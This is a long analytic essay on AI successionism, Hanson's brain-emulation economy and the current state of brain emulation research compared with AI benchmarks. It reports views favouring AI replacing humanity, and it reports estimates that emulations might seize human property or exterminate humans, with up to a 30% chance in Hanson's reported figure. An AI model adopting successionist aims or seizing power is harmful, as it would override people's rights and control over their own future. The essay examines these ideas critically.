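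Alexander also hopes that the successors would be curious and make art. Any powerful AI will study physics, because physics is useful even for a goal like making paperclips, but it may not make music. Human music might come from a drive to impress others or be a by-product of how our brains work, and ruthlessly optimising an AI for one goal might remove it. Alexander doubts that humans and AIs will merge by default, so people could not easily preserve curiosity and art by joining with the machines.

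Some of these conditions are easier to defend than others. Anyone who cares about welfare has to insist on consciousness, because without it nobody can enjoy anything. It is less obvious why a single vast mind that was happy and kind would be a worse successor than a billion small ones, or why a gentle species would be worse for having no music. Alexander may be describing what is good in any mind, or he may be describing humans, in which case his conditions still include some preference for humans.

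Alexander then supposes that the successors meet every condition, but something still bothers him. He imagines a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth, whose crew plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would say we should defeat them with a microbe or a computer virus if we could. He thinks calling this speciesism would be as strange as calling a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

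Alexander gives two reasons for resisting the fleet. The first concerns the aliens' character: if they want to exterminate us, they are not as superior as they think. The second is that people have basic rights to life, liberty and property, which they keep even when someone better comes along. This reason would apply even if the aliens were otherwise very good and had made one terrible mistake. So although Alexander judges successors largely by their character, he doesn't think a good character entitles them to our planet.

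Philosophers have found it difficult to explain why creating a new person cannot make up for killing an existing one. Peter Singer argued that some animals are replaceable in this way but that persons are not. He relied partly on a "debit view" of preferences, on which creating a preference is a debit that satisfying it only cancels, so satisfying new preferences cannot compensate for frustrating somebody's existing wish to live. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, argues that the debit view is untenable. If he is right, Singer's explanation fails, but persons may still be irreplaceable, and Alexander's appeal to rights does not depend on the debit view.

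### Successors as insurance

The objection that replacing humanity would harm living people no longer applies if humanity is already dying for some other reason. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024 that we should prepare AI successors for such a case. A published reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes the proposal as a kind of insurance policy. Lavazza and Vilaça regard human extinction as a tragedy, but they think that if runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic made it unavoidable, artificial successors could preserve some of what we value.

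The first objection is that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. The successors would also be vulnerable if AI were what destroyed us, because a hostile superintelligence might want their computers for its own purposes. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of successors might be able to resist if it were ready in time. But a network strong enough to protect itself from a hostile superintelligence could presumably protect us as well, and then we would not need it to replace us.

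Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that killed us might be a tolerable successor. According to the reply, this is unlikely because in the standard scenarios such a system is an unconscious tool pursuing a badly chosen goal, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. Its designers would have had no reason to give it the qualities that make a successor worth having.

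A deeper disagreement concerns successors that feel nothing. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that an AI could be psychologically continuous with one of us without being conscious. If beliefs, desires and memories are only patterns of cause and effect, an unconscious program might have them, and on a psychological view of identity a person might survive as that program. Surviving this way could even be good for the person, if achievements, knowledge and friendship benefit people apart from how they feel. The reply grants that the idea is coherent but argues that few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker. A novelist might finish her book during those years, but neither she nor anyone else would ever be aware of reading it. The reply therefore recommends reading the proposal as a case for building *conscious* successors and for developing tests of whether they are conscious.

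With that change, insurance is the easiest form of successionism to accept, since nobody has to give up a child or a planet. Someone who thinks that humanity ends with human bodies could support it, just as a childless man can leave his house to a stranger. The main danger is that the successors might take over while humans are still alive. To be useful after a sudden pandemic, they would have to be able to run a civilisation before it happened.

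### Who wants AI successors now

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape US government AI policy. Faggella described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity as a torch that now carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with tying our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

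Faggella also hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity, which includes the episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. He does not welcome every successor. The writer Robert Wright interviewed him in January 2026, and they discussed whether an AI has to be sentient, two traits of a worthy successor, and which kinds of succession to avoid (NonZero Newsletter, 2026).

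The people Vox met after the talks held different views. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company was content for no humans to survive, because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs, which had learned from human text. He was arguing from cultural descent rather than from whether the AIs would be happy or good, so even at a gathering devoted to worthy successors, at least one person counted inheritance as enough.

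Vox also counts effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible, as part of successionism. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has no special allegiance to biology. The investor Marc Andreessen has called the movement's thinkers his patron saints. Vox concludes that successionism is becoming highly influential, but attending a symposium on it is poor evidence of agreeing with it. The former congressman Brad Carson spoke there in favour of keeping AI as a tool, although Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed.

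Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label conceals a larger group, because many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to displace our species. They hope to become those posthumans themselves, by uploading or by merging with machines. In the terms used earlier, they apply the surviving-person test, while Faggella applies the character test. Torres objects to both views, but only the surviving-person test gives a reason to prefer an upload to an equally good AI.

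Alexander complains that the label covers too much. In *Against Against Handover*, from October 2026, he distinguishes successionism, the view that AIs should take over even at our expense, from what he calls handoverism, the idea that people might be better off with trustworthy AIs in charge. He imagines an honest and kind AI running for president against four human politicians. Somebody could vote for the AI purely for the sake of her own children, and she would then be giving up human power because she cares what happens to people.

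Some people inside the laboratories expect this outcome without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes one AI builder who said he did not prefer permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent machine, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball writes in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views rather than the company's, that the end of human primacy is the most common vision he encounters for how institutions will work, though people mostly leave it unspoken. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denies holding any such view. He says in a statement quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* that handing government to AI would be a terrible idea, even if it led to better decisions, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency.

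The wider public seems unenthusiastic. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research polled just over 2,000 Americans and found that they do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea might nevertheless spread among AI developers because it relieves the pain of believing that their work may end in disaster. The pain goes away if they can see the disaster as heroic, desirable or inevitable. This explanation is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't answer Shiller's argument, and people can also find comfort in the opposite belief, that nothing could ever deserve to replace them.

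### Preferring one's own kind

Some opponents of successionism admit that a definition of moral value should not mention biology. They object because they prefer their own kind, as people prefer their own families. A father would not let anyone sterilise his daughter so that cleverer and kinder strangers could take the place of her children. He can refuse without thinking that the strangers' lives would be worth less. He can also accept that other fathers feel the same, and join them in protecting everyone's right to feel that way.

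A successionist may answer that instinct proves little, since people also have an instinct to hurt those who cross them, and decent people learn to restrain it. But most people, on reflection, want to keep their love for their families and wish they were less vengeful. It is harder to say whether family feeling can extend to eight billion strangers and still exclude machines, because someone who watched an artificial child play and learn might find that she loved it too.

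People who hold this view can accept very large changes to humanity if each generation brings up the next and approves of what it is becoming. Our apelike ancestors turned into us in roughly this way, though without the approval. Suppose instead that the apes had farmed llamas for meat, and that the llamas had grown wise and good, gently sterilised the apes and inherited the Earth. The planet would have admirable rulers in both cases, but in the second the apes' line would have ended.

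A thought experiment about uploading tests how much this difference matters. A laboratory makes perfect emulations of a family and runs them 250,000 times faster than real time. The emulated people marry, bring up children and alter themselves a little in every generation. Ten thousand 25-year generations pass in one year of outside time. The latest generation then comes out to live on Earth in artificial bodies. If the emulations were conscious and all had full lives, someone who is glad that apes evolved into humans will find it hard to object, because this was the same kind of process, only faster.

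Now suppose a company designs a group of AIs from scratch that, by coincidence, have exactly the same personalities and abilities as the family's remote descendants. If only the successors' character matters, the two groups are equally good heirs. Many people would feel closer to the family's descendants, which suggests that how a successor came about can matter as well as what it is like.

The comparison is not quite fair yet, because the uploaded family's history also contains 10,000 generations of people whose lives were worth living. A successionist who cares about welfare can count those lives in its favour without caring about ancestry. To remove that advantage, we can imagine that the company's AIs also had 10,000 generations of equally happy predecessors. The remaining difference is that one line began with a family who chose to have children, and the other with a product team. Shiller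 would say that this difference has no moral weight, while an opponent would say it matters in the same way as whether grandchildren are one's own or someone else's.

Gradual change does not guarantee a good result. The first generation might be horrified by the last, even if each generation approved of the next. But no generation has to give way to strangers, and people can stop or slow down if they dislike where the changes are leading. A single decision to replace everyone offers no such chance, which matters a great deal if we are unsure whether the successors can feel.

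### A cruel upload and a kind AI

Suppose that a warlord who enjoyed torturing prisoners pays a laboratory to scan his brain. His emulation remembers the torture with pleasure and wants to torture more people. Suppose also that a conscious software AI looks after orphans and would be distressed to see them hurt. According to the surviving-person test, the warlord belongs to humanity's future and the AI does not. Someone who judges by character would say that the warlord has a weaker claim to that future than the AI because he is cruel, and that his human origin does nothing to strengthen it.

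He may still have rights. If Alexander is correct that nobody may kill a person merely because someone better is available, the laboratory should not delete the emulation to make room for a second AI. But a right to keep existing is much less than a right to govern or to fill a galaxy with copies of oneself.

Human origin can also matter as evidence. We know that human brains produce consciousness, so an exact working model of one is more likely to be conscious than a design with no such precedent. We also know roughly how people behave, and most of them do not try to take power by force. A cautious person who cares only about character might therefore prefer uploads at first. The preference would disappear if good tests showed that a particular AI was conscious and kind.

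However, Shiller's argument also applies to uploaded people. An emulation would not get arthritis, but it would keep the person's envy, prejudices and unfulfillable desires, because an accurate scan would copy them. If purpose-built minds could have more well-being on the same computers, his principle would favour letting the uploads gradually die out as well.

The character view also changes what is at stake in forecasts about power. In the earlier example, eight billion uploads live pleasantly on machines that AIs own and govern. Someone who wants human persons to control their own future will think the uploads have lost something important. Faggella might ask only whether the AIs are conscious and creating anything of value, and if they are, he could regard the arrangement as a success.

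## The case that brain emulations would run the economy and hold power

The eight billion uploads who live on AI-owned machines are weak partly because nobody needs their work. Hanson describes a different future, in which uploads do almost all the work and biological people retire. He sketched it in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and developed it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016).

The scenario begins with a laboratory that can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. Programmers do something similar when they write an emulator, which makes a new computer respond as an old one did so that it can run old programs without anyone rewriting them. To emulate a brain, engineers would need a detailed scan, a model of how each type of brain cell responds to signals, and a lot of cheap computing power. Hanson leaves aside whether the result would be conscious or the same person. An employer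 who wants a contract drafted only needs the emulation to work as the original did.

### How copying would drive down wages

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her training but not her job, her husband or her paintings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what the copy could earn. If lawyers' wages are well above the cost of running an emulation, the copy could even borrow the money for her own computer and repay it from her earnings.

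The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer competes with all the others, so the wage falls. Many uploads might refuse to make copies, but Hanson thinks a few willing ones would be enough to lower wages, as long as they could not conspire to keep them high. The wage would soon approach the lowest that any of these lawyers would accept, and a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman.

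Some invented numbers show how far this could go. Suppose that 100,000 human contract lawyers each earn $100 an hour, so clients spend $10 million an hour in total. Running an emulation at human speed costs $2 an hour, including hardware, electricity, cooling and loan repayments. Suppose also that clients buy more legal work as it gets cheaper and keep spending $10 million an hour, so the hourly wage is always $10 million divided by the number of lawyers at work, human or emulated. The human lawyers all quit when the wage falls to $20.

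| Copies at work | Human lawyers at work | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $100 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $50 |
| 500,000 | 0 | $20 |
| 1,250,000 | 0 | $8 |
| 5,000,000 | 0 | $2 |

Copying stops at five million, because another copy would earn less than she cost to run. This number assumes that clients spend as much in total as before, and so buy fifty times as much legal work. If they wanted no more legal work at $2 than at $100, 100,000 copies would replace the whole human profession.

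In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. He thinks this would happen by the time laboratories had scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. In the example, the wage would then be at most $8, and there would be at least 1.25 million copies.

According to a passage of the book quoted on the economics website Econlib, the extra pay that people now get for being clever or healthy would mostly disappear, because a brilliant emulation is as easy to copy as a dull one. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today. Human janitors might keep their jobs longer than human programmers, though, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

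Emulations could cut costs further by splitting off copies that last only a few hours. In a talk about the book, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for the last twenty years. Each day he split into a thousand copies, each copy did a two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. He remembers a life of leisure, although his copies spent more than 99% of their combined time working. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies would reduce the cost of work by a factor of two or three.

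### Faster minds and faster growth

An emulation on faster hardware would think faster. Hanson expects its cost to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If an emulated lawyer cost $2 an hour at human speed, she would cost about $2,000 an hour at a thousand times that speed. Her work would be no cheaper, but a client could get a thousand hours of it, about half a year of office work, in one hour.

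On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson's best estimate was that a typical emulation would run at a thousand times human speed. If a parliament of biological people debated a bill about emulations for a week, such an emulation would have nineteen years to help prepare a reply.

Hanson expects rapid economic growth mainly because factories could make workers, and less because of speed. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra workers, who take decades to raise and train. Once factories could make workers too, the economy could grow about as fast as factories could duplicate themselves. Hanson's evidence, quoted in Econlib (2016), includes 3D printers that can make about half of their own components in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times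 longer.

His second estimate comes from history. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and about 67-fold with industry. Another jump in that range would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson uses one month. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, and he calls this a weak clue.

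At that pace, with their number doubling every month, a thousand copies could become the five million lawyers in a little over a year.

### The few people whose copies would fill the jobs

Employers would have little reason to copy an average lawyer when the best one cost the same to run. Hanson therefore expects most emulations to descend from very few people. In 1994 he wrote that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs if scanning was expensive or the first uploads could already run very fast. In the book, he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one original person. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those now alive. In the talk and in an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he puts the number of originals behind most emulations at a few hundred.

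In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that the best person in the world at a task is four or five times as productive as the median person, but only about 3% more productive than the second best. Under the fiercest competition, the best clan could therefore demand only about 3% more pay than the second best.

At a wage of $2 an hour, the premium is six cents, which would hardly change any one copy's life. Hanson calculates that it would let her take about twenty more minutes of leisure a day. But five million copies would together earn an extra $300,000 an hour. He expects clans to manage finance, legal liability and politics as units, so a clan could be powerful even if every member was poor. He also thinks that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of cities and firms.

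On the surviving-person test, humanity's descendants would run this world, but almost nobody alive today would have a copy among them. Hanson told Horgan that he was already too old to have a chance of founding a successful clan.

### What biological people would own

Since biological people could not live on $2 an hour, Hanson expects all of them to retire. How well they lived would depend on what they owned. At the start they would own everything, including the land, the patents and the companies that make the computers. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 of shares that kept pace with it would be worth about $4 million after a year. But Hanson says in the talk that people without assets, insurance or some arrangement for sharing would run out of money and starve.

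Early investors could do especially well. While the lawyers still earn $50 an hour, each copy earns $48 an hour more than she costs to run, and she would have to share that surplus with whoever financed her. Later, competition would drive down the price of ordinary hardware along with wages. The lasting gains would probably go to owners of things rivals could not easily reproduce, such as a well-placed site with cheap power or a patent on the scanning process.

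In 1994 Hanson argued that almost everyone could gain if most people held shares in the firms that lent money to uploads, because their income from capital would more than replace their lost wages. In the book, he expects the total wealth of biological humans to rise fast while their share of all wealth falls. He thinks emulations would feel grateful to biological humans but would not respect them.

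The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected on Econlib when Hanson called biological humans "marginalized". If subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, Caplan says, we would consider them fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge, even if none of them ever ran a company. By this reasoning, emulations would run the economy as employees, while biological humans would hold power as shareholders. Caplan also objects to Hanson calling emulations our "descendants", because he believes almost everyone else would use that word for the biological humans.

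Hanson replied in his blog post *Caplan on Age of Em* that biological people could "for a while" own most of the emulations' world and decide how to use its spare resources. He had written "marginalized" because audiences at his talks were bothered that humans would no longer be central. But if biological people's share of wealth kept falling, they would gradually lose the power that comes with ownership.

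### Whether emulations would respect human property

Biological people could also lose everything at once if emulations took it by force. Hanson offers what he calls "a reasonable hope" that this would not happen, based on how we treat pensioners. Workers today do not kill retired people and take their savings, partly because some are their friends and relatives, and partly because doing so would threaten the courts and banks that workers rely on. Emulations who shared courts and banks with biological people would have a similar reason to leave them alone. In 1994 Hanson advised letting uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warned against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property, because segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

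Caplan replies that emulations would live through millennia in a single human year. He calculates that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be around 40%. This treats each generation's risk as independent, although a peace that had lasted for thirty generations might be fairly secure. It also assumes about 100 generations per year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.39. At a thousand times human speed, a year would hold only 40 generations of 25 years each, which would lower the risk to about 18%, still a terrible risk to run in one year.

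Hanson answered that Caplan had mistaken a hope for a guarantee. He wanted to point readers towards a way humans might survive, and said he could offer few assurances. After the two debated in public in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. In a comment on Econlib, Hanson corrected this to at most 30%. So he accepts that human-derived minds might end up in power after killing almost all humans.

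### Whether emulations could be copied freely and own themselves

The scenario also assumes that people may make and sell copies freely. If a government licensed only one million copies of the lawyer, the wage would stay at $10, and licence holders could collect up to $8 an hour for each copy. Unlicensed copying would be very profitable. Hanson thinks that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but only with extensive surveillance that would be hard to manage. If countries failed to coordinate, one of them would eventually allow unrestricted copying.

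He also argued in 1994 that if politicians delayed uploading, the result could be more unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads could run faster and make more copies before any rivals arrived.

Caplan doubts that the economy could grow so fast even if copying were legal. Zoning rules alone might prevent it, and key materials or locations might run short. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. Hanson replies that similar obstacles may have delayed farming and industry but did not stop them. That is a good answer to the claim that a large jump is impossible, but it gives no particular reason to expect the economy to double every month. The argument about wages does not depend on such rapid growth. Even if factories took thirty years to build enough hardware for five million lawyers, the wage would still end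 up near $2.

Another assumption is that emulations would legally control themselves. Caplan expects them to start out as slaves. *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes him arguing that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not either, and that humans would decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in. On Econlib (2016), he predicts that people would treat emulations much as they treat videogame characters. If he is right, the owners of emulations would hold the power, even though emulations would do the work.

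Hanson does not rule out slavery, but he sees no good reason to expect it for most emulations. He argues that fear and pain motivate creative people poorly, and that low wages would leave slave owners little profit. The profit argument only works once wages have fallen. Until then, a copy that brought in $50 an hour and cost $2 to run would earn its owner $48 an hour. The temptation to own emulations would therefore be strongest in the first years, when legislatures would be deciding what rights to give them.

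### If software AI comes first

Hanson's scenario also requires emulations to arrive before software AI of comparable ability. In the talk, he says he asked researchers with at least twenty years' experience in AI how far their field had moved towards human-level abilities in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At a constant rate, getting all the way would take two to four centuries.

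That forecast now looks much too slow. The podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork for a real café and shop, although he says current models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Meanwhile, nobody has emulated a human brain.

If software AI came first, Hanson's argument about wages would count against emulations. Suppose an AI could do an hour of the lawyer's work for 20 cents. Clients would then choose the AI over her copy at $2, for the same reason they chose the copy over a human at $100.

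In an undated post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that emulations would nevertheless keep many jobs. Mental work is so varied that one kind of mind is unlikely to be best at all of it, just as people still walk in a world with cars. Computers have been overtaking brains partly because their hardware keeps improving, and emulation would give human minds the same hardware. In the book he gave his analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future, and in this post he raised the estimate to 80%. But he also said the scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared, which is too small a share for them to be running the economy.

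Even in the original scenario, emulations dominate only briefly. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI could run at a competitive cost. He now expects the era to last a year or two of calendar time, which a typical emulation would experience as one or two thousand years. He says he can predict little about what would happen afterwards.

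## Whether brain emulation can arrive in time to compete with software AI

Hanson's emulations would dominate the economy only if they arrived before software AI could do the same work as cheaply. Companies already sell software AI to millions of people, but nobody has yet built a full emulation of a worm. Emulations could still come first if AI research stalls or governments hold it back for long enough.

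*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews brain emulation in five species and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Slow progress so far may therefore reflect a lack of people and money as much as the difficulty of the task.

### What an emulation has to copy

As Zanichelli and colleagues use the terms, a simulation of a brain only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at whatever level of detail its builders have chosen. Suppose an engineer trained a language model on a diary Ruth had kept for forty years. The model might write convincingly in her style, but if her husband asked about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would remember the holiday or report that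 it could not.

Building an emulation takes three capabilities. Researchers first record activity in living brains to learn how neurons respond to one another. They then preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them and trace every neuron and synapse to produce a wiring map called a connectome. Finally, they simulate the whole network on a computer and connect it to a real or simulated body. The recordings matter because a connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one reacts to another.

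### How far recording, mapping and modelling have come

No method has yet recorded any organism's whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes, the brief electrical pulses most neurons use to signal. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. The closest attempts have captured about 80% of the neurons in larval zebrafish and about half in the worm *C. elegans*. They use calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. The microscope typically takes between one and thirty pictures a second, too slow to catch individual spikes. A newer method that responds directly to voltage has exceeded 200 pictures a second, but only for a quarter to a third of the brain in a single zebrafish.

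Larger brains scatter the light used to image neurons. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons near the brain's surface, roughly 1% of the total. In people, a probe inserted during surgery can record about a hundred neurons for ten or twenty minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a recording of every neuron in a human brain to remain "permanently out of reach". Emulating a person will therefore require working out what the neurons do from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

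Mapping has gone further because a preserved brain doesn't move and a laboratory can spend years on it. Biologists published the worm's map in 1986 after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand, and complete maps of the fruit fly's brain now exist. The largest human sample is a cubic millimetre of tissue that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but people had checked and corrected only 104 of them in the original release.

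The table uses the figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and adds two estimates of computing needs. The estimate for the human brain scales the mouse figures by number of neurons, and the estimate for the zebrafish is based on its similarity in size to the fly.

| Species | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring map | Cost or labour | Computing for a simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | about 50% | complete, for about ten animals | $16,500 a neuron for the first map | an ordinary computer |
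| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | about 80% | whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | about $100 a neuron | probably one graphics processor |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | upper third of the brain | complete | 33 person-years of corrections for one map | one graphics processor |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 1% | 0.2% imaged | perhaps over $1 billion for corrections alone | 100 trillion operations a second, 1–2 terabytes of memory |
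| Human | 86 billion | about 100 neurons | 0.00007% imaged | 30,000 electron microscopes for ten years | about 120 quadrillion operations a second, 1–2.5 petabytes of memory |

At $100 a neuron, mapping one person's brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion at current prices. Researchers took nearly forty years to get from mapping the worm's 300 neurons to mapping the fly's 140,000, an increase of about 470 times. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, so at the same rate of growth, getting from the fly to a human would take more than eighty years. This projection is crude because the cost of tracing has been falling quickly, but it gives an idea of how much faster the field would have to move.

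Running the model is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Chinese project, the Digital Twin Brain, that simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. The simulation does not copy anyone's brain, since its wiring comes from scans that show only roughly which regions connect to which, but it does give a sense of the expense. An hour of simulated time took at least 910,000 processor-hours, which would cost at least $910,000 if a processor cost $1 an hour to run. For the emulated lawyer to cost $2 an hour, as in the earlier example, the price would have to halve about nineteen times. Better chips and software would provide some of that reduction, though a faithful emulation might also need more detail than the Digital Twin Brain had.

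### Why a map of the worm was not enough

The worm has only 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring map for forty years. Yet volunteers in the OpenWorm project, which began building a digital worm in 2011, have got little further than basic crawling. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the neurons in detail and feeds signals from the simulated body back to them. It can zigzag towards a chemical as a real worm does, but it does not simulate most of the worm's other behaviour.

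Part of the trouble is that worms send some signals outside their wiring. Researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond the synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. If human memories and moods depend on similar details, a laboratory could trace every connection in Ruth's brain and still produce an emulation that did not think like her.

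Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biology. The networks could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about twenty seconds. If the group's scaling trend holds, predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

These results are discouraging, but the worm may be unusually hard to emulate. Few of its neurons fire spikes, its body bends constantly under the microscope, and no single institute has had the money to collect all the necessary data. A much simpler model of the fly has done surprisingly well.

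### The "uploaded" fruit fly of 2026

In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 review, and his colleagues published a model of the fly's brain. It represents each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The wiring comes from a real fly's connectome. The team tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse, using what was known about how flies respond to sugar. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, which had not been known.

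The San Francisco start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body in March 2026. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from the graph of connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple neuron model. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The 91% appears to come from Shiu's 2024 tests, which did not involve a simulated body. If so, we can infer little from it about how closely the fly in Eon's video behaves like a real one.

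The video shows the fly walking, grooming and feeding. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a rebuttal published online, quotes Eon's admission that some links between brain and body were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand". Eon also cautioned that the work did not prove that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does. A real fly can remember being rejected by a mate, but nothing in Andregg's four ingredients would let the model form memories. The rebuttal accepts that joining the brain model to a body was useful engineering and objects mainly to the word "uploaded".

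Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that the brain model is right. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team released a preprint in which a neural network based on a *worm's* connectome controlled a digital fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents the hybrid as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. Eon says it relied on the fly's actual wiring, so the hybrid does not refute its model. But if a network based on a worm's connectome can make a fly's body walk, then walking does not show that a model reproduces the fly's brain. A better test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

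Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed definitions and measures of success before anyone announces another upload. The field has neither, which makes it hard to tell how fast it is improving. Progress in mapping is easier to judge. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. An earlier release of the map had about 166,000 neurons, and a mouse brain has about 400 times as many.

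### Software AI over the same period

Software AI does have agreed tests, and its scores have risen quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and just over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May METR had tested a model that reached at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

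The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

Neither test shows that AI can replace a person at work. A lawyer who failed at half her tasks would soon lose her clients, and a real job involves colleagues, interruptions and unwritten instructions. An emulation of a good lawyer could handle all this from its first day, because the original could. But the test scores changed a lot within months, whereas the next large step in emulation, a map of a whole mouse brain, is probably years away.

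### Why emulations might lose even if they worked

Once software AI can do a lawyer's work, clients have no reason to hire an emulation of the lawyer unless the emulation is cheaper or can do something the AI cannot.

An emulated lawyer would probably be more expensive than software AI. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Drafting a contract requires little of that, but a company could not safely delete the cerebellum without knowing what else it does. AI developers can leave out whatever a task does not require. They can also change a system's design or training data and try again, whereas the lawyer's brain was shaped by evolution and forty years of her life. Emulation's main attraction is that it does not require understanding how the brain works, but without that understanding, developers would struggle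 to improve the emulation.

Neuroscience might also speed up software AI. A laboratory that discovered how the brain learns from few examples could publish the method long before it could emulate anyone, and AI companies could use it immediately. In that case, spending more on emulation might make software AI that outcompetes emulations arrive sooner.

This argument is strongest if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything, which Hanson thinks unlikely. It also concerns only what emulations could earn, and a woman who uploaded to escape death might be glad to be alive even if nobody would hire her.

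### Whether AI could speed up emulation

AI has already greatly reduced the human work needed to map brains. In an early reconstruction of the fly's brain, a person took 11.2 hours on average to trace a neuron. With better software, the later FlyWire project needed about 19 minutes of correction per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues describe PATHFINDER, an AI system that reportedly lets people correct maps 84 times as fast, although that result comes from a preprint and applies to high-quality images. More capable AI might design better microscopes or learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and proteins.

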